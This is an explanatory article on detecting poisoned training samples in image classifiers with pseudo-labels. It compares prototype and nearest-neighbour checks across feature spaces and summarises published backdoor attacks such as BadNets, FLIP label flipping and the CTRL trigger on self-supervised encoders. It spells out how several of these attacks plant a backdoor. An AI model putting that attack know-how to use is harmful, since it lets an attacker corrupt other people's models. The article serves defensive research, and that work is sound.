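# Pseudo-labelling methods for detecting poisoned training samples

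## Poisoned training data and what a pseudo-label adds

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training examples. An attacker can change how the finished model behaves by altering a small part of the training set, without modifying the model directly. Training sets often come from the web or from paid strangers, and few owners can vouch for every example. One form of poisoning plants a backdoor. The model still classifies ordinary inputs correctly, but it assigns any input containing a certain pattern, the trigger, to a class the attacker chose in advance, the target class.

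Many defences therefore look for the poisoned samples. One family computes a second label, called a pseudo-label, from each training sample's content and treats the sample as suspect if the pseudo-label differs from its given label.

### How a poisoned training set produces a backdoor

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg introduced the backdoor attack on neural networks in *BadNets* (2017). They built a classifier for US street signs that lost less than 1% of its accuracy on ordinary images but classified a stop sign with a yellow Post-it note on it as a speed limit sign. In their scenario the attacker trained the model, as a dishonest cloud provider might. Chen and colleagues showed in the same year that poisoned examples alone are enough to plant a backdoor, even when the victim trains the model.

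Most experiments since then use CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs with 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Its ten classes, which include truck, deer, dog and cat, have 5,000 training images each.

The attacker pastes a small black-and-white patch into a corner of one of the truck images, changes its label from "truck" to "deer" and puts it back, then does the same to a few dozen more images from various classes. Training adjusts the network's weights step by step to bring its output closer to each image's label. The patched truck's wheels and cargo box don't help the network reach "deer", because thousands of correctly labelled trucks tie those features to "truck". The mislabelled images all have the patch and the clean ones lack it, so the easiest way to fit the mislabelled images is to tie the patch to "deer". The network then applies this link to new images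 as well, and classifies a patched frog as a deer. *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) describes the link as a shortcut, a rule that rests on the trigger alone and overrides everything else in the picture.

Two numbers measure the result. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the trained model classifies correctly. Attack success rate is the share of triggered test images that it assigns to the target class, but papers calculate this rate over different sets of images. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses all test images. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) leaves out images that already belong to the target class, because assigning them to that class is correct and doesn't show that the attack worked. Others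 count only images from a single source class, such as trucks. The rate can also be above zero when all the training labels are clean. In *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026), a network trained on clean labels classified 6.1% of triggered dogs as "cat", through ordinary confusion between the two animals. For trucks and deer the figure was 0.1%.

A backdoor attack needs very few poisoned samples. Turner and colleagues planted a working backdoor with 75 poisoned images, 0.15% of the training set. Qi and colleagues used 150 and reached an attack success rate of 99.9%. Their model's accuracy on clean images was 91.5%, compared with 92.0% for a model trained without poison. An owner who checks the model on ordinary test images would have no reason to worry about a drop of half a percentage point.

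### Who controls what

The attacker controls some share of the training samples, called the poisoning ratio, and supplies them before training starts, but cannot control the training process or edit the finished model. Assumptions about the attacker's knowledge vary. Turner and colleagues allow full knowledge of the network's architecture and training procedure, while Guo, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks*, allow none.

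The defender has the whole training set, with good and bad samples mixed, and controls training, so they can drop samples, give them less weight, change their labels, or retrain from scratch. They do not know which samples are poisoned, or even whether an attack took place. Some defences also assume a few samples that the defender has verified. Guo and colleagues require ten per class, which for CIFAR-10 is 100 images, compared with a training set of 50,000. Dey and Islam assume no trusted labels, only a public, pretrained network that turns images into vectors. Ten verified images per class are easy to get when the classes are trucks and deer, but harder when only a specialist can say what an image contains.

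### Four kinds of attacker-made sample

The patched truck labelled "deer" is a corrupted-label sample, meaning that it has a trigger and a label that contradicts its content. This contradiction makes it easier to detect. Turner and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images and ran it over a training set in which 100 of the 50,000 images were poisoned. They sorted the images by loss, which is high when the classifier assigns little probability to the image's label. Among the roughly 300 images with the highest loss, they found about 20 poisoned ones, many of them visibly mislabelled. A random sample of that size would contain fewer than one on average.

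That finding led Turner and colleagues to look for poisons with true labels, now known as clean-label attacks. Simply pasting the trigger onto images that already belong to the target class hardly works. Even when they poisoned a quarter of the target class, the attack success rate passed 50% for only one of the ten classes. A network can recognise a deer by its deer features, so it learns to rely little on the trigger. Turner and colleagues therefore made the images harder to classify before adding the trigger, either by blending them slightly towards another class with an image generator or by adding a small distortion computed to mislead a classifier. A person still sees the class on the label, but the network has fewer usable features and learns to rely on the trigger. With 75 distorted images, the attack succeeded more than half the time for half of the target classes.

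Cover samples carry the trigger but keep their true label, such as a patched truck labelled "truck". Qi and colleagues added them to make poisoned samples harder to detect. Many detectors rely on poisoned samples forming a separate cluster inside the trained network, which happens when the network classifies them by the trigger alone. With cover samples in the training set, the patch no longer always means "deer", so the network has to combine the trigger with other features of the image, and the poisoned samples end up closer to the clean ones. Cover samples also weaken the backdoor. In one version of the attack with 150 mislabelled samples, the success rate fell from 89.0% without cover samples to 76.5% with 150 of them and 56.5% with 450. To limit this loss, Qi and colleagues put a faint or partial trigger into the training images and used the full trigger only in the attack itself.

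The last kind leaves every image alone. Label flipping as such is old. According to the survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), Biggio and colleagues used it in 2011 to poison support vector machines, an earlier type of classifier. Planting a backdoor for a given trigger that appears in no training image is a much stranger feat, and Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023), in *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, managed it with an attack they call FLIP. They have in mind a group of colluding workers on a crowd-labelling platform, who receive clean photographs and send back some false labels. FLIP chooses those labels in three steps:

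1. The attacker privately trains "expert" models on a conventionally poisoned copy of the data, patched images included, and saves their weights along the way.
2. Starting from a saved set of weights θₖ, the attacker compares two training steps. One uses the poisoned batch and leads to θₖ₊₁. The other uses clean images with adjustable labels and leads to φₖ₊₁. The attacker tunes the labels to shrink ‖θₖ₊₁ − φₖ₊₁‖² / ‖θₖ₊₁ − θₖ‖², so that clean images with odd labels push the network in nearly the direction in which poisoned images would have pushed it.
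3. The tuned labels are scores spread over all ten classes. The attacker ranks the images by how far the best wrong class outscores the right one, and flips the labels at the top of the list.

Dey and Islam flipped 1,500 CIFAR-10 labels, 3% of the total, and measured an attack success rate of 99.7% on triggered truck images, with "deer" as the target. Jha and colleagues had reported 99.8% for the same set-up, while clean accuracy fell from 92.4% to 89.9%. The number of flips needed depends largely on which images are relabelled; relabelling random trucks as deer takes roughly ten times as many. The success rate also depends on the trigger. These figures are for a faint wave pattern spread over the whole image, and with a trigger of three altered pixels, 1,500 flips brought the success rate to only 29.9%.

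### A second label to compare with the first

Pseudo-labels come from semi-supervised learning, which deals with missing labels rather than false ones. In *Pseudo-Label*, Lee (2013) trained a network on a few labelled images and many unlabelled ones. Lee used the class to which the network currently gave the highest probability as the true label for each unlabelled image, and recomputed it at every weight update. With 100 labelled images of handwritten digits, this cut the test error from 21.9% to 16.2%. In *A Review of Pseudo-Labeling for Computer Vision*, Kage, Rothenberger and colleagues (2026) cite earlier self-training methods by Yarowsky in 1995 and Nigam and colleagues in 2000. They also apply the term more widely, for instance to training one network on another's outputs.

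In a defence against poisoning, the sample already has a label, and the defender uses the pseudo-label to check it. The defender trusts the sample if the pseudo-label p equals the given label y, and suspects it otherwise.

To compute p, the defender needs some measure of what an image contains. A neural network supplies one on the way to its answer: shortly before the output it has turned the image into a list of numbers, the feature vector. Dey and Islam's classifier, for example, produces 64 numbers per image. Images with similar content should have vectors that point in similar directions, and the usual measure of this is cosine similarity,

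cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖),

the inner product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Once every vector has been scaled to length 1, the inner product alone gives the answer.

Guo and colleagues compare each training image with one prototype per class, a reference vector they compute by averaging over the trusted samples of that class. The class whose prototype has the highest cosine similarity to the image becomes p (they later add a correction for class balance). Suppose the patched truck has a similarity of 0.8 to the truck prototype and 0.3 to the deer prototype. Then p is "truck" but y is "deer", so the method removes the image from training.

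The idea of testing a label against the content of similar samples is much older than this use of it. Dey and Islam trace it to edited nearest neighbours, a rule that removes a training sample when the samples closest to it have other labels. At its standard setting, their own version deletes a sample when more than half of its k nearest neighbours have a different label. *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* (2018) keeps such a sample but gives it its neighbours' majority label, which is effectively a pseudo-label, though it isn't called one. Where two classes overlap, this procedure relabels genuine samples as well as poisoned ones, and later versions of the method still have this problem.

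Two rates describe how well such a check performs. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of poisoned samples that it flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean samples that it flags. Because poisons are so rare, even a low FPR can mean that most flagged samples are clean. With 150 poisons among 50,000 images, a check with a TPR of 100% and an FPR of 5% flags all the poisons and about 2,500 clean images, so about 94% of the flagged images are clean.

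### What the rule can catch in principle

If the defender's pseudo-labels were always right, the four kinds of sample in an attack with "deer" as the target class would look like this.

| Kind of sample | Image | Given label y | Pseudo-label p | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted-label | truck with trigger | deer | truck | suspected |
| Clean-label | distorted deer with trigger | deer | deer | trusted |
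| Cover | truck with trigger | truck | truck | trusted |
| Label-only | unaltered truck | deer | truck | suspected |

The rule can catch corrupted-label samples because the attack depends on a false label. But this assumes that the network used to compute p has not learned the backdoor. If it has, the trigger makes it classify the patched truck as "deer", the two labels agree, and the poisoned sample passes. Guo and colleagues report this failure for strong backdoors, which their network learned early in training.

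A clean-label sample has no false label to find. The rule could still catch the poison by chance if the distortion pushed the feature vector far enough towards another class to make p wrong, but an attacker has good reason to avoid this.

Cover samples pass for the same reason, but letting them through does less harm because on their own they weaken the backdoor. Comparing labels can still catch the mislabelled samples they shield. Guo and colleagues found that cover samples, which Qi and colleagues designed to evade cluster-based detectors, make this check more effective. The network learns the backdoor more slowly when they are present, so its pseudo-labels stay reliable for longer.

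Label-only poisons seem ideal for the rule because the attacker changes only the labels, so no training image contains a trigger that could mislead the pseudo-label. However, a network trained on the flipped labels has been fitted to the errors it is supposed to find. An attacker can also look for images that would pass for either of two similar classes, such as dogs and cats.

The rule gives the same result for an honest mistake as for an attack. An annotator who labels a truck as a deer by mistake and a FLIP attacker who does so on purpose both produce a clean image with a false label, which is why Dey and Islam describe their audit as, mechanically, a tool for finding label errors. A flagged sample is therefore weak evidence of an attack. Jha and colleagues add that crowd-sourced labels are already noisy, so false labels from colluding workers can pass for ordinary errors. The difference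 seldom matters for training, since a false label is worth removing whoever put it there. It is more harmful to flag a correctly labelled but unusual image, such as a truck photographed head-on, because its pseudo-label is wrong. The defender then discards a good sample, quite possibly one of the more informative trucks in the set.

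## The features in which samples are compared

A defender can take feature vectors from the classifier they want to train anyway. They train it on the whole suspect dataset, run every image through it, and look for images whose vectors fall among those of a class other than their labelled one. Dey and Islam point out that four well-known detectors (Deep k-NN, spectral signatures, activation clustering and SPECTRE) all use features of this kind. However, a network trained this way has already learned to reproduce the labels under suspicion.

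### How false labels reshape the features

The output layer of an image classifier usually holds one weight vector per class. It takes the inner product of each with the image's feature vector, and the class with the highest result is the prediction. If a truck is labelled "deer", the loss falls when the truck's feature vector scores higher against the deer weights and lower against the truck weights. Training achieves this partly by adjusting the earlier layers, which produce the feature vector, so that the truck's vector moves towards those of real deer. In their FLIP experiments, Jha and colleagues observed that relabelled images drifted into the target class's part of the feature space during training. By the end, the nearest neighbours of a flipped truck are likely to be deer and other flipped trucks. These are all labelled "deer", so a check that compares the truck's label with theirs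 won't flag it.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process*, trained networks on poisoned CIFAR-10 images with and without the labels, and projected the features onto a plane. With labels, the triggered images formed a separate cluster, both in the patch attack with false labels and in Turner and colleagues' clean-label attack. Without labels, they lay among images of their true class. The images were the same with and without labels, so the labels must have caused the clustering.

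### The same check in four feature spaces

Dey and Islam measured how much the choice of features matters. They kept the poisoned labels, the detectors and the scoring fixed, and changed only the features. The labels were the FLIP labels with 1,500 flips, and the classifier under attack was a ResNet-32, a small convolutional network. They compared four feature spaces:

- the 64-number vectors of a ResNet-32 trained on the poisoned labels;
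- the same layer of a ResNet-32 trained in the same way on the correct labels;
- the 384-number vectors of the smaller of two versions of DINOv2, with 22 million weights;
- the 768-number vectors of the larger version, with 87 million weights.

DINOv2 is a public image encoder, a network that turns images into vectors. Meta trained it on a large collection of unlabelled images. Dey and Islam did not train it further, so no CIFAR-10 label influenced it.

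Four detectors were run in each feature space. Two compare an image's label with the labels of its nearest neighbours, and the other two check whether the image resembles another class's prototype more than its own class's. Each detector gives every image a suspicion score, and two metrics measure how well the scores separate poisoned images from clean ones.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned sample scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Random scoring gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, depends on precision, the share of flagged samples that are poisoned. To compute it, one goes down the ranking from the most suspicious sample and averages the precision at each poisoned sample. A random ranking has an AUPRC roughly equal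 to the poisoning ratio, which is 0.03 here.

AUROC and AUPRC can differ widely when poisons are rare. Suppose a detector ranks 1,500 clean images first, then all 1,500 poisoned ones, then the remaining 47,000 clean images. Each poisoned image outranks 47,000 of the 48,500 clean ones, and AUROC mostly reflects these low-ranked clean images, so it is 0.97. But the first 1,500 images that the defender would delete are all clean, and because AUPRC reflects the top of the list, it is only 0.31.

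On the harder pair of classes, with dogs relabelled as cats, the simplest neighbour check had an AUROC of 0.546 using the poisoned network's features, 0.967 using the smaller DINOv2's, and 0.995 using those of the network trained with correct labels. The AUPRC figures below also cover a prototype check that excludes each class's outliers when computing its prototype.

| Check and class pair | ResNet-32, poisoned labels | ResNet-32, correct labels | Smaller DINOv2 | Larger DINOv2 |
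|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours, truck to deer | 0.26 | 0.97 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| Neighbours, dog to cat | 0.05 | 0.86 | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| Prototypes, truck to deer | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Prototypes, dog to cat | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.87 |

None of the four detectors worked well on the poisoned network's features, and for dogs and cats they barely beat a random ranking. Using the smaller DINOv2's features instead raised the prototype check's AUPRC by about 0.7 on both pairs, with a 95% confidence interval of less than 0.03 either way.

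Every detector Dey and Islam tried failed in a bad feature space, but the choice of detector still matters a great deal in a good one. For dogs and cats, moving the neighbour check from the poisoned features to the smaller DINOv2 raised the AUPRC from 0.05 to 0.35. Replacing the neighbour check with the prototype check on the same DINOv2 features gave a larger gain, from 0.35 to 0.73. These results support a slightly weaker claim than Dey and Islam's conclusion that the feature space decides the result, rather than the statistic computed in it.

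The network trained on correct labels is a control. It has the same architecture, the same images and the same 64 numbers as the network trained on poisoned labels, yet its features make the checks almost perfect. The poor results with the other network therefore come from fitting the poisoned labels, rather than from using a small supervised classifier or only 64 numbers. The control cannot serve as a defence, since anyone who has the correct labels has nothing to check. Its scores are best read as an upper limit, because it learned the true label of every image that the detectors then examined.

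The larger DINOv2 improved every detector on both pairs. The prototype check gained 0.018 on trucks and deer, where there was little room for improvement, and 0.143 on dogs and cats. A better encoder seems to help most when the classes look alike.

A defender who has already trained the poisoned network could also rank images by its loss instead of comparing features, as Turner and colleagues did with a classifier trained on trusted images. Ranking by the poisoned network's loss gave an AUPRC of 0.36 for trucks and deer and 0.10 for dogs and cats, which was somewhat better than the neighbour check on the same network's features but far worse than either version of DINOv2.

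### Detectors that need the poisoned model

Frozen features do not help every detector. Activation clustering takes all images with the same given label, splits their feature vectors into two groups and flags the smaller group as suspicious. It does not check whether a label fits its image. On the images labelled "cat", Dey and Islam measured an AUROC of 0.903 for this method with the poisoned network's features and 0.122 with DINOv2's. The second value is so far below 0.5 because the method ranked most of the flipped images as less suspicious than most of the real cats.

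About 6,500 images carried the label "cat", and 1,499 of them, or 23%, had flipped labels. On DINOv2's features, activation clustering split the class 47.7% to 52.3%, so it had evidently grouped the images by some difference other than the flipped labels. Training on the poisoned labels creates the separate group that activation clustering is meant to find, and an encoder trained without those labels would not be expected to produce one.

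The poisoned network's features still hold information about the poison, since the flipped images form a recognisable group inside the target class. But these images sit closer to the cats than to the dogs, so comparing labels cannot use this information. Dey and Islam therefore limit their claim to checks that compare a sample with its given label, which include all the pseudo-label methods.

### Features learned from the suspect images without labels

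A defender who has no suitable public encoder can train one on the suspect images without using their labels. This is self-supervised learning, and the defences here mostly use a contrastive form of it such as SimCLR. The training program makes two altered copies of each image by cropping, flipping or recolouring it at random. It then adjusts the network so that copies of the same image get similar vectors and copies of different images get dissimilar ones. Images with similar content tend to get similar vectors too, even though the training uses no labels.

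False labels cannot distort these features because the training does not use labels, but triggers might, since the poisoned images are still in the dataset. Huang and colleagues argue that the random alterations damage the trigger too much for the network to learn it. For example, a crop can easily cut off a trigger patch in the corner of an image.

*Backdoor Defense through Self-Supervised and Generative Learning* (Sabolić, Grubišić and Šegvić, 2024) supports this for simple triggers. It compares the features of the same images before and after adding a small patch. The patch moved the feature vectors very little, and a triggered image remained much more similar to its original class than to the target class. A patched truck labelled "deer" therefore still gets the pseudo-label "truck", which contradicts its given label.

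They also compared different features in their own defence, which models how each class's features are distributed, removes samples that fit another class better, and later relabels some of them. They tried features from a supervised ResNet-18, from SimCLR and from CLIP, an encoder that OpenAI trained on images and their captions. The attacks put triggers in the images and poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10. When the trigger was a faint picture blended into the whole image, the attack success rate on the final classifier was 76.4% with supervised features, 0.8% with SimCLR and 0.9% with CLIP. When the trigger was a small patch, the rates were 6.0%, 0.1% and 0.1%. The supervised features also lowered clean accuracy to about 76% in both cases, compared with 91% or more for the others.

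Supervised features did work against a third attack, which bends the image slightly. The defence held the success rate to 0.4% with them, compared with 1.4% with SimCLR. Features learned from poisoned labels therefore don't fail against every attack, but they are unreliable, and a defender who doesn't know which attack to expect cannot tell whether they will work.

The evidence on clean-label poisons is less settled. In Huang and colleagues' plots, Turner and colleagues' distorted images lie close to their true class, while Sabolić and colleagues found them displaced from the clean images altogether. Both findings rely partly on projecting hundreds of dimensions onto two, which can distort distances, but neither would help the pseudo-label check much.

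Training an encoder also takes time. It accounted for most of the roughly 100 minutes that Sabolić and colleagues' defence took to run on CIFAR-10. Dey and Islam's pass through the smaller DINOv2 took under five minutes, about 8% of the time needed to train their classifier once.

### How a trigger can enter self-supervised features

Attackers can plant backdoors even when the training data has no labels. Saha, Tejankar and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, did this by adding a patch to a small part of an unlabelled image collection. Li, Pang and colleagues (2022), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning*, developed a stronger attack named CTRL, which adds the trigger only to genuine images of the target class. If the target is "deer", for example, the attacker alters only images of real deer.

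Li and colleagues explain why this works with a simplified model. Let x be a deer image, r the trigger and x* the deer with the trigger, and suppose that the encoder f mixes the two in proportion:

f(x*) = (1 − α) f(x) + α f(r), with α between 0 and 1.

Contrastive training increases the similarity between two altered copies of x*. If a plus sign marks the second copy, their inner product is

f(x*) · f(x*⁺) = (1 − α)² f(x) · f(x⁺) + α² f(r) · f(r⁺) + α(1 − α) [f(x) · f(r⁺) + f(r) · f(x⁺)].

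The first term grows when the two copies of the deer match, and the second when the two copies of the trigger match. The last grows when the trigger's vector points in the same direction as the deer's. Training raises the whole sum, so it also pulls the trigger's vector towards the deer's. After training, adding the trigger to a picture of a truck moves that picture's vector towards the deer's. The proportional mixing holds only approximately in real encoders, but the argument shows that the attack exploits the property that makes contrastive features useful, which is that altered copies of an image get similar vectors.

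The trigger has to survive the random alterations for this to happen. Li and colleagues therefore strengthen certain frequencies in the image's colour channels, which produces a faint repeating pattern over the whole picture. Any crop still contains some of it, and people hardly notice small changes in colour. The attacker can put a weak version in the training images and later activate the backdoor with one twice as strong.

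With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, CTRL reached an attack success rate of 85.3% on a classifier built on SimCLR features, and 61.9% and 74.9% with two other contrastive methods. Saha and colleagues' randomly placed patch reached 33.2% on SimCLR in the same comparison. When Li and colleagues always placed that patch in the lower right corner, the rate was 10.5%, about the same as random guessing among ten classes. This fits the idea that the features only pick up a trigger if cropping leaves it intact.

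Like other clean-label samples, the poisoned deer pass a pseudo-label check, and they can also help other poisoned samples pass it. Once the encoder has learned to associate the trigger with deer, the attacker could add truck images that contain the trigger and are labelled "deer". Their vectors would shift towards those of deer, so their pseudo-labels might well match the false label.

### Testing a defence built on such features

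VIBE, a defence that infers a clean label for every sample while it trains the classifier, starts from self-supervised features learned on the poisoned images. In *Seal Your Backdoor with Variational Defense*, Sabolić, Grcić and Šegvić (2025) compared it with a plain linear classifier and with DBD, the defence of Huang and colleagues, against the CTRL attack on CIFAR-10. They repeated the test with MIMIC, an addition to SimCLR meant to keep backdoors out of the features. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then attack success rate, in per cent.

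| Features | Linear classifier | DBD | VIBE |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 81.0 / 64.3 | 51.4 / 30.6 | 84.5 / 26.8 |
| SimCLR with MIMIC | 61.9 / 7.7 | 49.8 / 0.0 | 71.6 / 4.2 |

VIBE did better than the alternatives, but with ordinary SimCLR features, more than a quarter of the triggered images were still assigned to the target class. MIMIC lowered that share to 4.2% but also reduced clean accuracy by 13 percentage points, a loss few owners would accept as a routine precaution. MIMIC also helped the plain linear classifier, so much of the protection came from repairing the features.

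Sabolić and colleagues found that the CTRL attack worked only if they stored the poisoned images as 32-bit decimal numbers. Ordinary image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and rounding to that format destroyed the effect. An attacker who plants pictures on the web would therefore need a trigger that survives rounding. Sabolić and colleagues also could not reproduce Saha and colleagues' attack.

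Their second test used an attack designed for VIBE's own pre-training, which uses a contrastive method called All4One. They optimised a faint trigger covering the whole image to bring the feature vectors of triggered images as close as possible to the target class's average. The trigger could change each pixel value by at most 32 on the 255 scale, and they poisoned 10% of the training set. The attack success rate was 99.2% with ordinary training and below 1% with VIBE. VIBE's clean accuracy was about 94.5%, and it assigned the poisoned images to their actual classes.

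This is a good result, but the attack is probably an easier test than CTRL. Its trigger is optimised against a fixed encoder and may not mislead the new one that the defender trains on the poisoned data. The attack also puts its trigger on images of other classes, such as trucks, frogs and ships, so contrastive training is unlikely to tie the trigger to the target class as it does with CTRL. An attack that combined the two ideas would be a more informative test.

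### What a frozen public encoder assumes

An encoder that someone else trained earlier avoids most of this, because the attacker's images had no influence on its weights. But its frozen features still encode the trigger, and a classifier trained on them can learn to connect it with the false label. In the same paper, Sabolić and colleagues trained an ordinary linear classifier on the frozen features of a very large DINOv2 model, using the poisoned labels. On average, the attacks succeeded 6.7% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 57.7% of the time on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. VIBE on the same features kept the average at or below 0.6% on both datasets. A defender who uses an outside encoder therefore still has to correct or remove the poisoned labels.

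The defender also has to trust whoever supplied the encoder. According to *DEFUSE* (2026), an attacker can poison the unlabelled data that an honest developer collects, or train a backdoored encoder and publish it on a model-sharing platform. *FIDA* (2026) explains that BadEncoder, an attack of the second kind, alters an existing encoder so that it gives triggered inputs the vectors of a chosen target and treats clean inputs normally. A downloaded encoder is difficult to check because some defences need the original training data, which *BackdoorIDS* (2026) notes users often cannot get.

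A backdoored encoder threatens a pseudo-label check mainly if the defender's training set contains the trigger that the encoder responds to. That would normally require the same attacker to have access to both the encoder and the dataset, or one attacker to know which trigger the other had used. A label-only attack such as FLIP adds no trigger to the training samples, so it would not activate the encoder's backdoor. Sabolić and colleagues nevertheless advise taking encoders only from trusted providers or training them with methods that resist poisoning.

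The other assumption is that the encoder's features suit the kind of image being checked, which Dey and Islam list as the first limitation of their work. A vote among nearest neighbours in DINOv2's features classifies 96.3% of CIFAR-10 correctly. The encoder was not trained on the CIFAR-10 labels, but its training images included many trucks, dogs and cats. In medical scans, satellite images or factory inspection photographs, images of the same class might not lie close together, and the check would then flag good samples and miss bad ones. Dey and Islam did not test such data. If only a few per cent of the labels are false, a defender can roughly estimate beforehand how well the encoder separates the classes by measuring the share of images whose neighbours carry the same label.

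## Pseudo-labels from class prototypes and from neighbours

A defender can give each training image a pseudo-label by comparing its feature vector either with one prototype per class or with the vectors of the few closest training images. Both methods take only a few lines of code, but they fail in different circumstances.

### The prototype rule

The rule has four steps:

1. Run each image through the encoder to get its feature vector fᵢ.
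2. Divide the vector by its length: sᵢ = fᵢ / ‖fᵢ‖.
3. For each class j, average the scaled vectors of that class's reference images. The result is the prototype cⱼ.
4. Give the image the class whose prototype has the largest inner product with it: pᵢ = argmaxⱼ cⱼ · sᵢ.

The average of several vectors of length 1 is shorter than 1 unless they all point the same way. A class with varied images therefore gets a shorter prototype, which lowers its inner product with every image. Dey and Islam avoid this by scaling each prototype back to length 1, while Guo and colleagues define the prototype as the average.

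A yes-or-no comparison of pᵢ with the given label y discards useful information. Dey and Islam use a graded score instead:

score(i) = maxⱼ (cⱼ · sᵢ) − c_y · sᵢ.

The maximum runs over all classes, including y, so the score cannot be negative. A score of zero means that no other prototype matches the image better than that of its given label, so the pseudo-label equals the given label and the sample is label-consistent. The patched truck labelled "deer", with similarities of 0.8 to the truck prototype and 0.3 to the deer prototype, scores 0.5. A real deer with similarities of 0.60 to the deer prototype and 0.62 to the horse prototype scores 0.02. The yes-or-no rule flags both images, but the truck's score is much higher.

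In Dey and Islam's two main experiments, about 92% of the images scored exactly zero. The other 8% were roughly 4,000 images, but the attacker had flipped only 1,500 labels. A defender who deleted every image with a wrong pseudo-label would therefore lose more than 2,000 correctly labelled images.

The graded score is harder to threshold because a difference between two cosines has no natural cutoff. A cutoff of 0.5 flagged only 61 images in the truck-to-deer attack and three in the dog-to-cat attack. Otsu's method, which finds the cutoff that best divides a histogram into two groups, needs no labels and did far better. In the truck-to-deer attack, it flagged 1,405 images and caught 88% of the flips, and about 94% of the flagged images had false labels. In the dog-to-cat attack, it flagged 1,630 images and caught 71% of the flips, and about two-thirds of the flagged images had false labels.

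### Prototypes from trusted samples

Prototype-Guided Robust Learning (PGRL), a defence by Guo and colleagues, computes each prototype by averaging the vectors of ten images that the defender has verified. No poisoned sample enters the average, so the attacker can shift the prototypes only by influencing the network that produces the vectors. PGRL also corrects for class imbalance, because early in training almost every image may lie closest to the same prototype.

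Guo and colleagues tested smaller reference sets on CIFAR-10 with a trigger pattern in the corner and 5% of the training set poisoned.

| Trusted images per class | False positive rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.92 |
| 6 | 0.04 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.87 |

A smaller reference set reduced accuracy and the amount of clean data kept, but it did not weaken protection, since the true positive rate stayed at 0.99 and the attack success rate at 0.01 throughout.

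These numbers measure PGRL as a whole, so they are weaker evidence about prototypes than they seem. PGRL also uses the trusted images to start the network's training and to give low or negative weights to training images that lie far from them. Against this attack, the label check on its own caught only 1% of the poisons, so the weights must account for nearly all of the detection. Guo and colleagues also attribute the lost accuracy to the negative weights, which make the network unlearn clean images that PGRL has wrongly flagged. A defence that left such images out of training instead would probably lose less accuracy.

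A simple model gives some idea of how many images a prototype needs. Suppose that two images of the same class have a cosine similarity of ρ on average, and that they deviate from the class's true direction in unrelated ways. The average of n images then has a cosine similarity of

√( ρ / (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n) )

with the true direction. For ρ = 0.5 this is 0.71 with one image, 0.87 with three, 0.95 with ten and 0.995 with a hundred. The first few images therefore help most, provided they are a fair sample. Ten photographs of deer in snow would break the assumption of unrelated deviations, and their average would partly represent snow.

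### Prototypes from the suspect labels

Without verified images, Dey and Islam average over all images with a given label to form its prototype. With about 5,000 images per class, chance variation hardly matters, but false labels affect the prototypes meant to check them.

In the dog-to-cat attack, 23% of the images labelled "cat" had flipped labels, and nearly all of those were dogs. Let a be the direction of real cats and b that of real dogs, both of length 1, and suppose that their cosine similarity is 0.6. The average for "cat" is then

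0.77a + 0.23b,

which has a length of 0.926. Its inner product with b is 0.77 × 0.6 + 0.23 = 0.692, and dividing by the length gives 0.75. A typical dog's similarity to the "cat" prototype has risen from 0.60 to 0.75. The "dog" prototype barely moves, because the images that keep that label are still dogs.

A typical dog labelled "cat" still gets the pseudo-label "dog", but its score falls from 0.40 to 0.25. Less typical dogs may escape detection. For example, a dog might have a similarity of 0.70 to the dog direction and 0.64 to the cat direction. Its similarity to the contaminated "cat" prototype is 0.71, so its pseudo-label changes to "cat" and its score drops to zero.

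The damage depends on the share of false labels within a class, which can be far higher than the poisoning ratio. The 1,500 flips were only 3% of the training set, but almost all of them carried the same label. In a dataset of the same size with 100 classes of 500 images, 1,500 flips into one class would outnumber its correctly labelled images three to one, and its prototype would no longer represent the class.

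Dey and Islam's remedy is a trimmed prototype. They compute a provisional average for each label, drop the 20% of images farthest from it, and average the rest. In the best case, all the dropped images would be dogs, leaving about 200 dogs among the remaining 5,200 images labelled "cat". A typical dog's similarity to the prototype would then fall back to 0.62.

On the smaller DINOv2's features, trimming raised the AUPRC only modestly, partly because the untrimmed prototypes already worked quite well. Trimming is also likely to remove some odd-looking cats along with the dogs. Dey and Islam tried trimming only 20%, which happens to be close to the 23% of false labels in the attacked class. If most images in a class were mislabelled, the provisional average would lie near them and trimming would remove the genuine images.

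### A vote among neighbours

The neighbour check uses no averages. For each image, it finds the k training images with the most similar vectors, called Nₖ(i), and calculates the share that carry a different label:

d(i) = (1/k) Σ 1[yⱼ ≠ yᵢ], summed over the images j in Nₖ(i).

The bracket is 1 if the two labels differ and 0 if they agree. The pseudo-label is the most common label among the neighbours. Zhu, Dong and Liu (2021) break ties at random in *Detecting Corrupted Labels Without Training a Model to Predict*.

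Deleting images with d(i) above 0.5 is slightly stricter than deleting those whose pseudo-label doesn't match their given label. For example, an image labelled "deer" might have nine neighbours labelled "deer", six labelled "truck" and five labelled "horse". Its pseudo-label is "deer", which matches, but 11 of its 20 neighbours have other labels, so d(i) is 0.55 and the image is deleted.

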